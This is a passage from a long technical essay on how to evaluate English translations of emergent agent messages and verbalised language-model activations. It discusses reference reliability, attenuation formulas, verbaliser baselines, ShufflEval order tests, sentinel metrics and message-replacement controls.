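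Lim and colleagues used a translation model to estimate these probabilities for human and machine translations. The correlation was negative within most source segments but between 0.625 and 0.685 over whole collections. Accuracy and fluency scores based on human error marks were also negatively correlated within most segments, while their correlation over the whole WMT collection was 0.392. Over a second collection, of translations by Russian learners, it was −0.085. Lim and colleagues count this as another case of the paradox, but the overall correlation is also negative, so the sign does not reverse.

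The theory also doesn't explain the human scores very well. Segments with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities were no more likely to have one in the human scores. Some of the negative correlation may come from MQM itself, since annotators file each error under one category. If one translation's only flaw goes under accuracy and another's under fluency, the scores will look like a trade-off even if neither quality had to be sacrificed for the other.

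Still, someone choosing among several translations of one message needs the correlation within a segment. If it is negative, the smoothest translation will tend to be less accurate. Someone choosing by smoothness would then pick "a zebra standing next to a tree" over the more accurate "tall spotted animal by some branches".

### Fluent English from an unreadable message

A translator built on an English language model can write English before it has processed any agent messages. If it learns nothing from the messages, p(x | y) is the same for every English sentence, and the translation that maximises p(x | y) × p(y) is the most common sentence.

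Partial understanding has a similar effect. Suppose a message conveys that someone is playing tennis but not the player's sex, and captions in the training data mention men playing tennis three times as often as women. "A man is playing tennis" and "a woman is playing tennis" fit the message equally well, so a translator that always picks the most likely sentence will write "a man" every time. A reader can't tell that "man" came from the training captions rather than the message.

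Broken English can reveal a complete failure, as it did when Levy and colleagues translated messages from untrained agents. Fluent English is much less informative about whether the meaning is right. Someone reading a translated agent message has only the English, which did little to help participants in Martindale and Carpuat's study recognize wrong translations.

### Does a verbaliser describe the model or itself?

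Researchers have tested a similar kind of translator with controls that are mostly missing from research on agent messages. A language model processes text as activations, which are long vectors of numbers inside the network. In activation verbalisation, a second language model, the verbaliser, turns the activations of the model under study, the target, into English. These activations are not an emergent protocol, because the target did not develop them to communicate with another agent. But the verbaliser has the same weakness as a translator of agent messages, because it can already write fluent English and has knowledge of its own.

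*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of verbalising activations. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The benchmark questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the target model's input.

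As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations. For a Llama model, the baseline and LIT were both right 64 percent of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38 percent of the time. For a Ministral model, the baseline scored 68 percent, LIT 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the verbaliser conveyed anything beyond the input text.

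They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the target's activations, and had a language model answer the questions from the reconstructed text alone. This method was right 82 percent of the time on country currencies, compared with 79 percent for LIT, but 58 percent of the time on athletes' positions, compared with 66 percent for LIT. Recovering the input and answering from general knowledge would be enough to do well on much of the benchmark.

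To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version of this dataset, names hinted at the attributes. LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time, but a model with no information about these people was still right 36 percent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes so that names no longer helped, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 percent. In the last version, they made up the attributes as well, and both methods scored zero on all six.

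They then varied which model had learned the made-up facts. The table gives accuracy for the Llama models, averaged over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Accuracy in the last row was about as high as when both models knew the facts, even though the target had never encountered these people or their attributes. If the verbaliser were describing the target, accuracy should have been zero. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the later tests had at most ten possible answers per attribute and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. But even a lucky guess had to come from the verbaliser, because the target didn't know the made-up words.

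A translator that adds a tree to every giraffe because it has learned to from captions makes the same kind of mistake.

### Replies from the developers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of this criticism in *Activation Oracles*. They trained verbalisers on about a million examples of more varied tasks, such as predicting the text before or after a set of activations. They also built their own version of the dataset with shuffled attributes, because the original was not public. The target's input contained only a person's name, and the verbaliser had not been trained on the biographies.

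For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without verbaliser training to about 14 percent with all the tasks. Accuracy reached 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5, though the extra tasks made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the low figures partly reflect a hard test. The trained targets answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not represent those facts reliably.

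This is good evidence that a verbaliser can convey some facts that only the target has learned, but much weaker evidence that any particular answer is right. At 14 percent accuracy, about six answers in seven are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalisers often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards both models when the recovered activation closely matches the original. They note that this objective does not require the explanation to be readable or to have the same meaning as the activation. In practice, they keep the explanations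 readable by starting both models on summaries of text and penalising drift in the wording.

Some explanations passed a stronger check than sounding plausible. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result would be hard to explain if the text had nothing to do with the model's plans.

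They also found explanations with false details. One named a specific Korean chronicle, although the text concerned Korean historical records in general. False claims usually fitted the topic, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on themes than on details, and more on claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for verifying single claims.

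Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this follows from the training goal, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test of the same idea on one published pair of models, in which the reconstructor scored how well different explanations fitted an activation. The activation's own explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions with one altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2 percent of the time (standard error 6.7 points). Chance is 50 percent, so this is very weak evidence that the reconstructor can tell them apart.

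The test covered only 35 conversations and assumed that the original explanation was true. Where that explanation was wrong, there was no right answer to prefer, which would push the result towards 50 percent.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce such errors by training a verbaliser to reconstruct the target's input text, then rewarding versions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. In one setup, where a small model decoded a larger Llama model's activations, the gist score rose from 0.346 to 0.625 and the detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. The same language model supplied the rewards and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

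The text also became much more repetitive after the extra training. The share of outputs consisting largely of repeated four-word runs rose from 1.5 percent to 36.6 percent. Someone judging by fluency would probably choose the version that preserved less of the meaning.

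## What is a reference worth when its writer guessed the meaning?

A professional translator may write stiffly or follow the source too closely, but they know the source language, so their references usually get the meaning right. Nobody knows an emergent protocol, and researchers don't even know how to divide its messages into words. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) compares decoding one to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race", where the universals of human communication may not apply. Human languages, for example, tend to have short words for common things, but some trained agents send their longest messages for the most frequent inputs. Most people would guess from human habit and misread these messages in much the same way.

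Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, face the same problem with sperm whales. To define a correct translation, they imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale. If f is a translator and f⋆ is the mermaid,

error rate of f = share of messages x for which f(x) ≠ f⋆(x)

When English has no words for what a whale is talking about, the mermaid might write "(something about echolocation)". A reference ought to be what she would write, but she doesn't exist. Every real reference for an agent message is therefore either a guess at what she would write or a text that someone wrote for another purpose.

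### Four substitutes for the mermaid

| Text | What its writer knows | What it is a reference for |
|---|---|---|
| A caption | the target photograph | the photograph |
| What a person said in the same game | the situation and the task | what people say in that situation |
| A guess from examples of use | situations in which the sender used the message | the message, as far as the examples reveal it |
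| A description of a built-in code | the rules of the code | messages in that code only |

Captions are easy to collect, but their writers never saw the agents' messages. People who play the agents' game at least have the same task, but they may talk about different things than the agents do in the same situation. Andreas and colleagues therefore treated people's phrases only as possible translations.

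Of the four, only a guess from examples is meant to state what an emergent message means. Researchers can sometimes check such a guess by using it. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), one agent guides another through a simulated space. The messages correlated strongly with the second agent's actions, and the researchers learned to use the code themselves, sending messages that took the agent along preset routes. Guesses about messages describing photographs are harder to check, because the receiver's choice reveals much less about how it interpreted the message.

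More examples don't always settle a guess. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this kind of decoding with Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. Suppose a guesser has worked out the word order and knows that "siarc" eats "eog" and "eog" eats "bennog". They also know that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids. "Siarc" could then be a shark or a salmon, and repeating the two Welsh sentences would not help, however many times it was done. In the original example, a third sentence, in which "siarc" eats "siarc", identifies it as a shark because the English facts include sharks eating sharks.

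Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model of language. Their bound on the translator's error includes a term that more source text doesn't reduce, and that term is larger for simpler languages. A guesser who can see the photographs has more information than the translator in this model. But agents in referential games often develop very simple codes, so some ambiguity may remain.

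Researchers can avoid guessing by designing the code themselves. The reference translations are then correct by construction, but they give no evidence of what another pair of agents means by "s40".

### When guesses err independently

Suppose a metric scores a large set of translations twice, first against the mermaid's references and then against guessed ones. Wrong guesses raise some scores and lower others. If these errors are unrelated to the correct scores and to the quality of the translations, the reliability of the guessed references is

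R = variance of scores against correct references ÷ variance of scores against guessed references

and

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

A metric's true correlation with the actual quality of the translations is the one it would achieve with correct references. Psychologists call the loss from incorrect references attenuation, and they use the same formula for tests that measure a trait imprecisely.

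We can't calculate R, the reliability of the scores, directly without correct references. But we can estimate it by having two people guess the meaning separately and correlating the scores their references produce. If R is 0.25 and the metric's correlation would be 0.60 with correct references, the observed correlation is 0.60 × √0.25, or 0.30.

More writers help. If researchers score each translation against k writers' references and average the results, the reliability becomes

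R_k = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

Using five writers instead of one raises reliability from 0.25 to 0.625, which gives an observed correlation of 0.47. With twenty writers, the correlation rises to 0.56. It cannot exceed 0.60, because the metric itself has faults.

### When guesses err together

Agreement between writers is a good estimate of reliability only if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that all the writers share a third of the error variance, perhaps because they all name the most obvious object. The table compares the observed correlations.

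| Writers | All error independent | A third of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.42 |

A single writer's reference is equally good in both columns. But when the writers share some of their error, the scores from two of them correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.25. A researcher who used that correlation to estimate reliability would think the references twice as reliable as they are, and would greatly overestimate how much extra writers would help.

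Shared errors can also favour one translator over another. In the earlier averaging example, translator A was better than B by 0.2 points per message, and the metric's random error had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose B likes to add the sort of detail that captions contain, and the guessed references favour it by 0.3 points as a result. On average, B now scores 0.1 higher, so the chance that the metric picks A from n messages is

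Φ((0.2 − 0.3) × √n)

The chance of getting the right ranking is 46 percent with one message, 16 percent with 100 and about 2 percent with 400. Unbiased references would have given the right ranking almost every time with 400 messages. Adding writers lowers the chance further. If they halve the random error, it falls to about 2 percent with only 100 messages.

### Five people write "a giraffe"

Levy and colleagues suspected that the agents in their category game, where every distractor shows the same kind of object as the target, relied on camera angle, background and object size. Their reason was that the sender used only 56 percent of the available symbols, compared with 66 to 73 percent in the other games.

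Suppose they are right, and the sender uses a certain message for photographs of one large subject in front of open ground. When the target is a giraffe, the nine distractors are giraffes too, so the word "giraffe" would not help the receiver and the message need not include it. Five annotators look at the target and guess what the message means, and all five write "a giraffe".

Here are the ROUGE-L scores of three translations against that reference, with precision and recall combined as F1.

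| Translation | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| "a giraffe" | 1.00 |
| "a giraffe standing next to a tree" | 0.44 |
| "one large subject, open ground behind" | 0 |

The correct translation scores lowest. The translation "a giraffe" gets full marks, although someone reading it could only guess which of the ten photographs it meant. Because the annotators agree perfectly, the estimated reliability is 1 and the attenuation formula predicts no loss.

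A giraffe is the natural thing to mention, so the five annotators weren't careless, and a sixth would probably mention it too. Annotators would be more likely to get the meaning right if they could compare the giraffe photographs that got this message with those that got a different one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar point about the games themselves. A round needs several targets to show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle".

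Real protocols may be less extreme than this. Translations from the category game had a higher average BLEU score than those from the random game, which suggests that the messages carry some information about objects. The background may also often be enough for a translator to guess a typical caption.

### Messages vaguer than English

"A giraffe" gets the message's topic wrong, but a reference can also get the topic right and be more definite than the source. Gain and colleagues note that a human reference for their sentence about Ravi, Mohan and "his proposal" might attribute the proposal to Mohan. A candidate that kept the ambiguity would then lose points for being faithful, while one that also attributed the proposal to Mohan would gain points for a reading the source doesn't support.

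Gain and colleagues mention that some target languages require a translator to mark gender, number or politeness even when the source doesn't specify them. Several translations are then equally acceptable, but a single reference records only one translator's choice.

Anyone who writes an English reference for an agent message has to make choices of this kind. If the sender uses the same message for one sheep and for a whole herd, the message doesn't indicate number, but the writer has to choose between "an animal" and "animals". They could write "one or more animals, outdoors", but a translator trained on captions will seldom produce a match, because captions are rarely so guarded. A reader of Ravi's sentence can list the two possible owners of the proposal, whereas someone guessing at an agent message doesn't know which details it leaves open.

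Vagueness has to have a limit, however. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* observes that the true descriptions of a model's internal state always include empty ones, such as "the model is processing text". If a scoring rule accepted any true description, a translator could win by writing nothing of interest. The paper therefore measures informativeness as

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of all cases for which description c is true. With logarithms to base 2, a description that fits every photograph has an informativeness of 0, and one that fits an eighth of them has 3. A good reference would be the most informative description that is still true whenever the sender uses the message. For the sheep, that is probably the clumsy phrase with "one or more".

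### How well do people guess?

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that there has been little study of how to interpret agents' messages. In a small experiment in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) showed 15 people a language model's descriptions of made-up flags and asked them to pick the right flag from ten. Participants were right 85 percent of the time when the descriptions were in ordinary English, but 43 and 31 percent of the time with two codes that the model had invented and nobody had explained to them.

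Random choice would give 10 percent, so people understood something. However, the model that invented these codes was trained on human text, and a made-up word can hint at its meaning by resembling a real one, which "s40" does not. Picking from ten flags is also easier than writing a reference, because the options limit what the description could be about. Someone who misreads half of a description may still pick the right flag.

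Some games come with labels, so no one has to guess the meaning. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) uses games in which the sender sees a set of objects, some of which are marked as targets by a rule such as "red triangle". The receiver has to find the objects that fit the rule. The researchers know the rule, so they know which concepts each message should convey.

Their method counts how often each of the sender's symbols, which they call words, occurs in messages for each concept. It then looks for the best one-to-one dictionary, the pairing of words and concepts with the highest total count. The score is

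score = total count for the paired words and concepts ÷ Σ max(words in the message, concepts in the rule)

where the sum runs over all messages. Suppose the sender uses "w1 w2" for a blue triangle and "w2 w3" for a red one. The best dictionary pairs w1 with blue, w2 with triangle and w3 with red. Those pairs occur once, twice and once, for a total of 4. Each message has two words and two concepts, so the denominator is also 4 and the score is a perfect 1.

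Trained agents scored between 0.23 and 0.73. In one game with 50 concepts, the sender used only 18 words, yet the receiver classified 86 percent of the objects correctly. The dictionary score was 0.38, and 55 percent of the concepts had no word of their own, so many of the words must have covered several concepts each. Even the best possible dictionary that assigns one concept to each word would therefore often produce references that are too specific.

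The labels are references for the game's rule, which may differ from what the sender conveys. If most of the red objects in a set were near the top, a message for "red" might really mean "near the top", and the label wouldn't show this. The method also needs a finite list of concepts and a label for every round, and photographs of everyday scenes come with neither. *CtD* (2026) later used the score as one of five measures of compositionality, which is how far agents build complex meanings from simpler parts. Compositionality is a property of the protocol, so a high score wouldn't show that a particular message had been translated correctly.

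### Judges of Pali

Classical texts are a useful comparison because few people can read them, but those few can check translations for everyone else. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Many Pali terms have several defensible English renderings, so Metzger used an existing human translation only as an aid to judging. Judges saw the Pali, the human translation and the model's translation, and decided whether the model's translation was valid or contained a minor or major error.

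A panel of three other language models judged 3,000 candidates by majority vote. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, judged 500 of the same candidates and agreed with the panel on 72.4 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.559. The panel rejected 97.4 percent of the translations that Metzger considered wrong, but Metzger agreed with only 64.5 percent of the panel's rejections.

Voting did no better than the best single model, which matched Metzger 73.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.569. If three judges are each right 73 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, their majority will be right about 82 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because these judges chose among three labels, but the lack of any gain suggests they tended to make the same mistakes.

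The evidence has some weaknesses. Metzger chose the 500 candidates to include many difficult or disputed cases, and one person's verdicts served as the standard. Metzger and the models also saw the same human translation, so an error in it could have misled all of them.

The three judging models also scored each candidate from 0 to 100 without seeing the human translation. A candidate that the panel had judged a major error got a worse score than another candidate in 97.0 percent of comparisons. With Metzger's verdicts as the standard, this fell to 92.4 percent. The models may have benefited from being compared with their own earlier judgments. But the figure fell further, from 88.5 to 78.9 percent, for a second group of models that had no part in the verdicts, so the difficulty of Metzger's 500 cases probably explains much of the drop.

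These judges could score Pali translations without a reference because they had learned some of the language. In a small trial, a version of COMETKiwi, a metric trained mostly on modern languages, ranked the same candidate translations almost at random. The COMETKiwi result is a better guide to how judges would score agent messages, which none of them has learned to read.

### Ways to record doubt

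One remedy is to have writers record how confident they are in each guess, and give less weight to the references they doubt. This helps if confident guesses are more often right, which researchers could check on a code whose meaning they know. It would not have helped with the giraffe, because all five annotators would have been confident.

Writers could also list several readings of a message. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes two cases that such a list can confuse, one where all the readings are true and another where a single reading is true but nobody knows which. If "a large subject" and "open ground" are both part of the meaning, a translation that gives either one deserves some credit. But suppose the writer thinks only one is right and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A translation that matches only the second then has an expected score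 of 0.2, but it would score 1 if researchers took the best match, as Levy and colleagues did with their five captions. A list also doesn't help if the correct reading is missing from it, as it was from all five guesses about the giraffe.

A more thorough remedy is to replace English references with sets of situations. The reference for a message is then the set of photographs for which the sender uses it. Raters read a translation and mark every photograph it fits, and the score measures how much the two sets overlap. This is close to the belief matching of Andreas and colleagues, which also defines meaning by situations.

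Suppose a collection has 100 giraffe photographs, and the sender uses the message from the example for 20 of them. Precision is the share of the photographs the raters marked that are among those 20, recall is the share of those 20 that the raters marked, and F1 combines the two as before.

| Translation | Photographs it fits | Of these, in the sender's set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one large subject, open ground behind" | 24 | 18 | 0.82 |
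| "a giraffe" | 100 | 20 | 0.33 |
| "a giraffe standing next to a tree" | 40 | 4 | 0.13 |

The correct translation now scores highest. "A giraffe" loses points for being too vague, and the translation with the tree loses points for adding a detail that mostly doesn't apply. The sheep are no longer a problem either, since a set can contain both single animals and herds, so nobody has to choose between singular and plural.

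This works only if the sender has used the message often enough. If a message occurs once, the raters have only one photograph and face the same problem as the captioners. Raters also can't distinguish between features that always occur together. If every giraffe on open ground was also in bright sunlight, "a sunny scene" would score as well as the correct translation, just as "salmon" fitted "siarc" as well as "shark" did. New photographs that show one feature without the other would help, but only if someone thought to test for sunlight.

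The set also describes only how the sender uses a message. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies don't check whether agents interpret messages the same way, as long as they coordinate successfully. A sender might use a message for large subjects on open ground while the receiver responds only to the open ground. A translation that was right for one would then be wrong for the other, and researchers would need a separate set for each.

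Raters will sometimes disagree about which photographs a translation fits. But they only have to read English and look at pictures, so their mistakes are more likely to be independent, and adding raters can average out independent mistakes.

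## How could a metric be tested when no one knows the right translation?

Nobody can rate translations of agent messages against their true meaning, so a metric for them can't be tested in the usual way. Researchers could instead look for a property that distinguishes correct translations from wrong ones and that a reader can see in the English alone. They could also test the metric on a code whose meaning they know, then ask whether the result holds for codes that agents develop themselves.

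### Does the translation make sense in order?

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a method called ShufflEval for evaluating a whale-to-English translator without playing sounds to whales. It relies on most texts and conversations making more sense in their original order. The translator translates each segment (a turn, a sentence or a paragraph) without seeing the rest. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled, and picks the more plausible version. If the translation is correct, the model should usually pick the original order. If the translator made the content up, nothing would make the segments fit together in that order.

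An example from Goldwasser and colleagues suggests how strong this signal can be. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned about the same probability to an opening that mentions a reef and one that mentions an ocean basin. When both continued with "At the reef, there were a lot of sea turtles", the reef version was about 10,000 times more probable than the ocean basin version.

For translated segments y₁ to yₙ and a random reordering π,

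loss = P(the judge prefers y_π(1), …, y_π(n) to y₁, …, yₙ)

A loss of 0 is perfect, and segments that read equally well in any order give a loss of 0.5. Paradise and colleagues estimate the loss from ten reorderings of each text. They show the judge each pair twice, swapping the positions, because some models tend to pick whichever version comes first. If the shuffled version wins 3 of the 20 comparisons, the loss is 0.15 and the score is 0.85.

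### Three translations from Santali

Paradise and colleagues had three language models translate a Wikipedia article from Santali, a language of eastern India. GPT-3.5's version is about forest people and wild animals, GPT-4's is about the Sarna religion, and GPT-5's is about a railway line in the city of Patna. All three are fluent enough to pass for an article. Someone who doesn't read Santali can't tell which is right, but the English article on the same subject shows that GPT-5's is.

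The difference showed when the models translated each paragraph separately. GPT-3.5 wrote about forest fires, an uprising against the British, and a thirsty crow that drops stones into a water pot. GPT-4 wrote about a famine in Lanka, the meaning of dreams, and a flag-raising festival where people who break the rules turn into turtles. GPT-5 wrote about the railway throughout, so only its paragraphs have an order that could be recovered.

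GPT-5's translations also show how coarse the shuffle test is. Both say passenger trains started running in 1974, while the English article says they ran until 1974. The Santali article may differ from the English one here, but if this is a translation error, the test would probably miss it because the dates are still in order.

### How well did ShufflEval do?

The main test used ten articles from each of ten languages with small Wikipedias. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of every article. GPT-5 judged the order, and GPT-4 gave each translation a separate score from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the English article. Paradise and colleagues then checked whether the two scores agreed.

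They repeated the test on ten deliberately strange languages invented by GPT-5, which also wrote ten texts in each language and their English translations. Speakers of one language, Odrial, are federations of limbs, and a clause can change author halfway through when the limbs vote. The translators received a full description of each language. The table gives the correlations between the two scores after averaging.

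| Averaged by | Wikipedia articles | Constructed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The correlation was only 0.54 for single Wikipedia articles. Averaging makes the scores look much more reliable than they are for any one text, as it does with ordinary metrics.

The 0.96 also depends on including translators that differ in quality as much as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5. *Tangled up in BLEU* describes correlations of up to 0.9 across all systems, but these fell markedly when only the best few were compared, and some turned negative among the best four. No people rated the translations in Paradise and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5 was one of the translators, judged order and wrote the constructed languages, so its biases could have affected both sides of the correlation. However, the English Wikipedia articles aren't direct translations of the originals,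 and Paradise and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have lowered the correlations.

### Messages that have no order

Paradise and colleagues propose the method only for "sufficiently complex languages". If the turns in a simple code don't depend on one another, even a perfect translation reads equally well in any order. A perfect translator then gets a loss of 0.5, the same as one that makes everything up. Single messages in a referential game don't depend on one another because each round has a new target, so "a giraffe", "tennis" and "a desk with a computer" make as much sense in one order as in another.

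A metric can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a bad translator a high score. If every segment began with a number, and the numbers increased from one segment to the next, a translator that got only the numbers right would score perfectly. Paradise and colleagues expect that anyone who looked at the translations would notice this.

ShufflEval may suit agents that have longer exchanges, such as when one agent guides another through a simulated space. Researchers could also give a referential game an order by using successive frames of a film as targets. But if the film showed daylight fading, a translator could pass the test by correctly translating only the descriptions of the light, just as one that correctly translated only the numbers could.

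### Protocols with a known meaning

Researchers could also follow the example of the constructed languages and test metrics on protocols they write themselves. They can then say what each message means, which photographs it covers and which details it leaves open.

Goldwasser and colleagues did this on a small scale to check their theory of translation without examples. They generated random languages, with nine items in a typical source language, and found that the best-scoring translator made fewer mistakes when the languages were richer. Testing a metric on one built-in protocol is therefore not enough, because a translator's errors may depend on how rich the protocol is.

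The protocols should also differ from English in ways that learned codes might. One could have two symbols for the same meaning, or one symbol with several meanings. Another could describe the background and ignore the object. Some messages could end in repeated symbols that mean nothing. For example, "k3 k9 k9" might mean "two or more animals, near water", with the second k9 as filler.

Texts in constructed languages also need to be checked for leaked translations. Paradise and colleagues found English translations within the texts of one of their constructed languages, Talhi, and removed the translations.

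### Translations with planted errors

The next step is to write translations with known faults. Here are some for "k3 k9 k9".

| Translation | Fault | Fluent? |
|---|---|---|
| "Some animals near water" | none | yes |
| "Animal, more than one, water is close" | none | no |
| "Some animals" | omits the water | yes |
| "A herd of zebras drinking from a river" | adds the zebras, the drinking and the river | yes |
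| "A single animal near water" | wrong number | yes |
| "A man on a court with a tennis racket" | unrelated | yes |

The second row matters because a metric that measured only fluency would pass the test if the better translations were always more fluent. Clumsy and fluent English should therefore be equally common at every level of error.

Machine translation research already uses planted errors, for example in ACES. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) combined them with comparisons between judges and human annotations to validate a method for scoring interpreted conversations. But planted errors may be tidier than real ones, so the test should also include the output of translators trained on the built-in protocols, the way Levy and colleagues trained theirs.

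### Ratings from people who know the meaning

People then rate how much of the true meaning each translation preserves. They see a description of that meaning and several photographs that the message covers. The wording of the description should vary between raters, in case they favour translations that resemble it. Other people rate fluency from the English alone.

Researchers should withhold the true meaning from the metric, because it won't be available when the metric scores translations of a learned protocol. The metric should use only what would be available then, such as the message, a caption, or references guessed by people who saw examples of use but not the rules. Researchers can then score the same translations again with the true meaning as the reference. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how reliable the guessed references are and how much error they introduce.

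Next they compare the metric's scores with the adequacy ratings, per translator and per message. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives three criteria for choosing the statistic for this comparison: it should measure something people can interpret, tell metrics apart, and rank them consistently.

Dilanni and Deutsch tested statistics by adding noise to human scores and measuring how far the noisy scores still agreed with the originals. Pairwise difference Pearson was robust both to random noise and to changes that favoured one system. It is known to be sensitive to extreme scores, so they suggest capping them. With the cap, it seems a sensible choice for single messages.

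### Metrics that see too little

A metric can also agree with human ratings by using information that shouldn't be enough to judge a translation. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues introduced sentinel metrics to detect this in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024). They trained three copies of a language model to predict human ratings, one from only the candidate translation, one from only the source and one from only the reference.

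In the official segment-level ranking for WMT 2023, the candidate-only sentinel came tenth of 33 metrics, just ahead of COMET and BLEURT. When Perrella and colleagues calculated Pearson's correlation over all Chinese-to-English translations at once, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth and COMET ranked ninth.

The source-only sentinel probably did so by giving low scores to sources that are hard to translate. This shortcut stopped working when Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same source. Under that comparison, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, rose from seventh to joint first, and the candidate-only sentinel fell from third to eleventh, level with BLEU.

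Some of the best metrics may also rely on shortcuts like this. Two versions each of XCOMET and MetricX correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 with the source-only sentinel, but only at 0.63 to 0.65 with human ratings. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics and the sentinels have similar designs and training data, which would make their scores similar even without shortcuts. They also found that one XCOMET version almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, although people had rated many of these perfect or nearly perfect.

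Perrella and colleagues made another sentinel to test tie-calibrated accuracy by adding tiny random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's scores. This broke ties but never reversed the order of two different scores. In a version of the data without human ties, the noisy copy would rank second under tie-calibrated accuracy and the original second to last.

For agents, researchers could train a sentinel metric that sees only the candidate translation, using adequacy ratings from some built-in protocols, and test it on others. It might learn that raters penalise long, detailed translations, or that they seldom penalise cautious ones. If a metric can't beat the sentinel on single messages, there is no evidence from this test that it measures adequacy.

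### Fluent translations of the wrong message

A more direct control gives each message a fluent translation that belongs to another message. The test uses two messages with different meanings and a correct translation of each. The metric scores both translations against the first message, then against the second, and should score the correct one higher each time. A metric that uses only the English will favor the same text both times, so its accuracy will be exactly 50 percent, however well it measures the quality of the English.

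Neither text should fit the other message, which takes care to ensure because agents reuse messages and different messages can overlap in meaning. Some of the pairs should also be close, such as one animal near water and several animals near water. Otherwise a metric could do well just by distinguishing animals from tennis.

Another control gives every message the same generic caption, such as "a man on a street with a car". That caption has an average ROUGE-L score of 0.52 against three captions quoted earlier: the woman with the tennis racket, the dog on the bed and the man with the cell phone. It gets only the man right, and most of the score comes from "a", "on" and "with". Levy and colleagues' translators averaged between 0.34 and 0.37 over their whole test sets. The comparison isn't fair, because those three captions are unusually formulaic, but scoring the generic caption over a whole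 test set would take only minutes. If it outscored a translator that raters preferred, the metric would be giving text high scores for sounding like a caption.

These controls belong in a separate table, where their very bad translations can't inflate the correlation.

### What message replacement found between language models

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) used the same kind of replacement on messages between pairs of language models, where the sender passes on its internal states instead of text. Developers usually evaluate such systems by how many problems they solve. Zhang and Emu asked whether a gain in problems solved comes from the content of the message.

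They ran the receiver with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, and with a message that the sender had written about a different problem in the same test. If U is the share of problems solved,

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of content about the current problem. The table gives both in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two mathematics tests.

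| Test and model | Total effect | Any message | Content about this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smaller model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, larger model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, smaller model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, larger model | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

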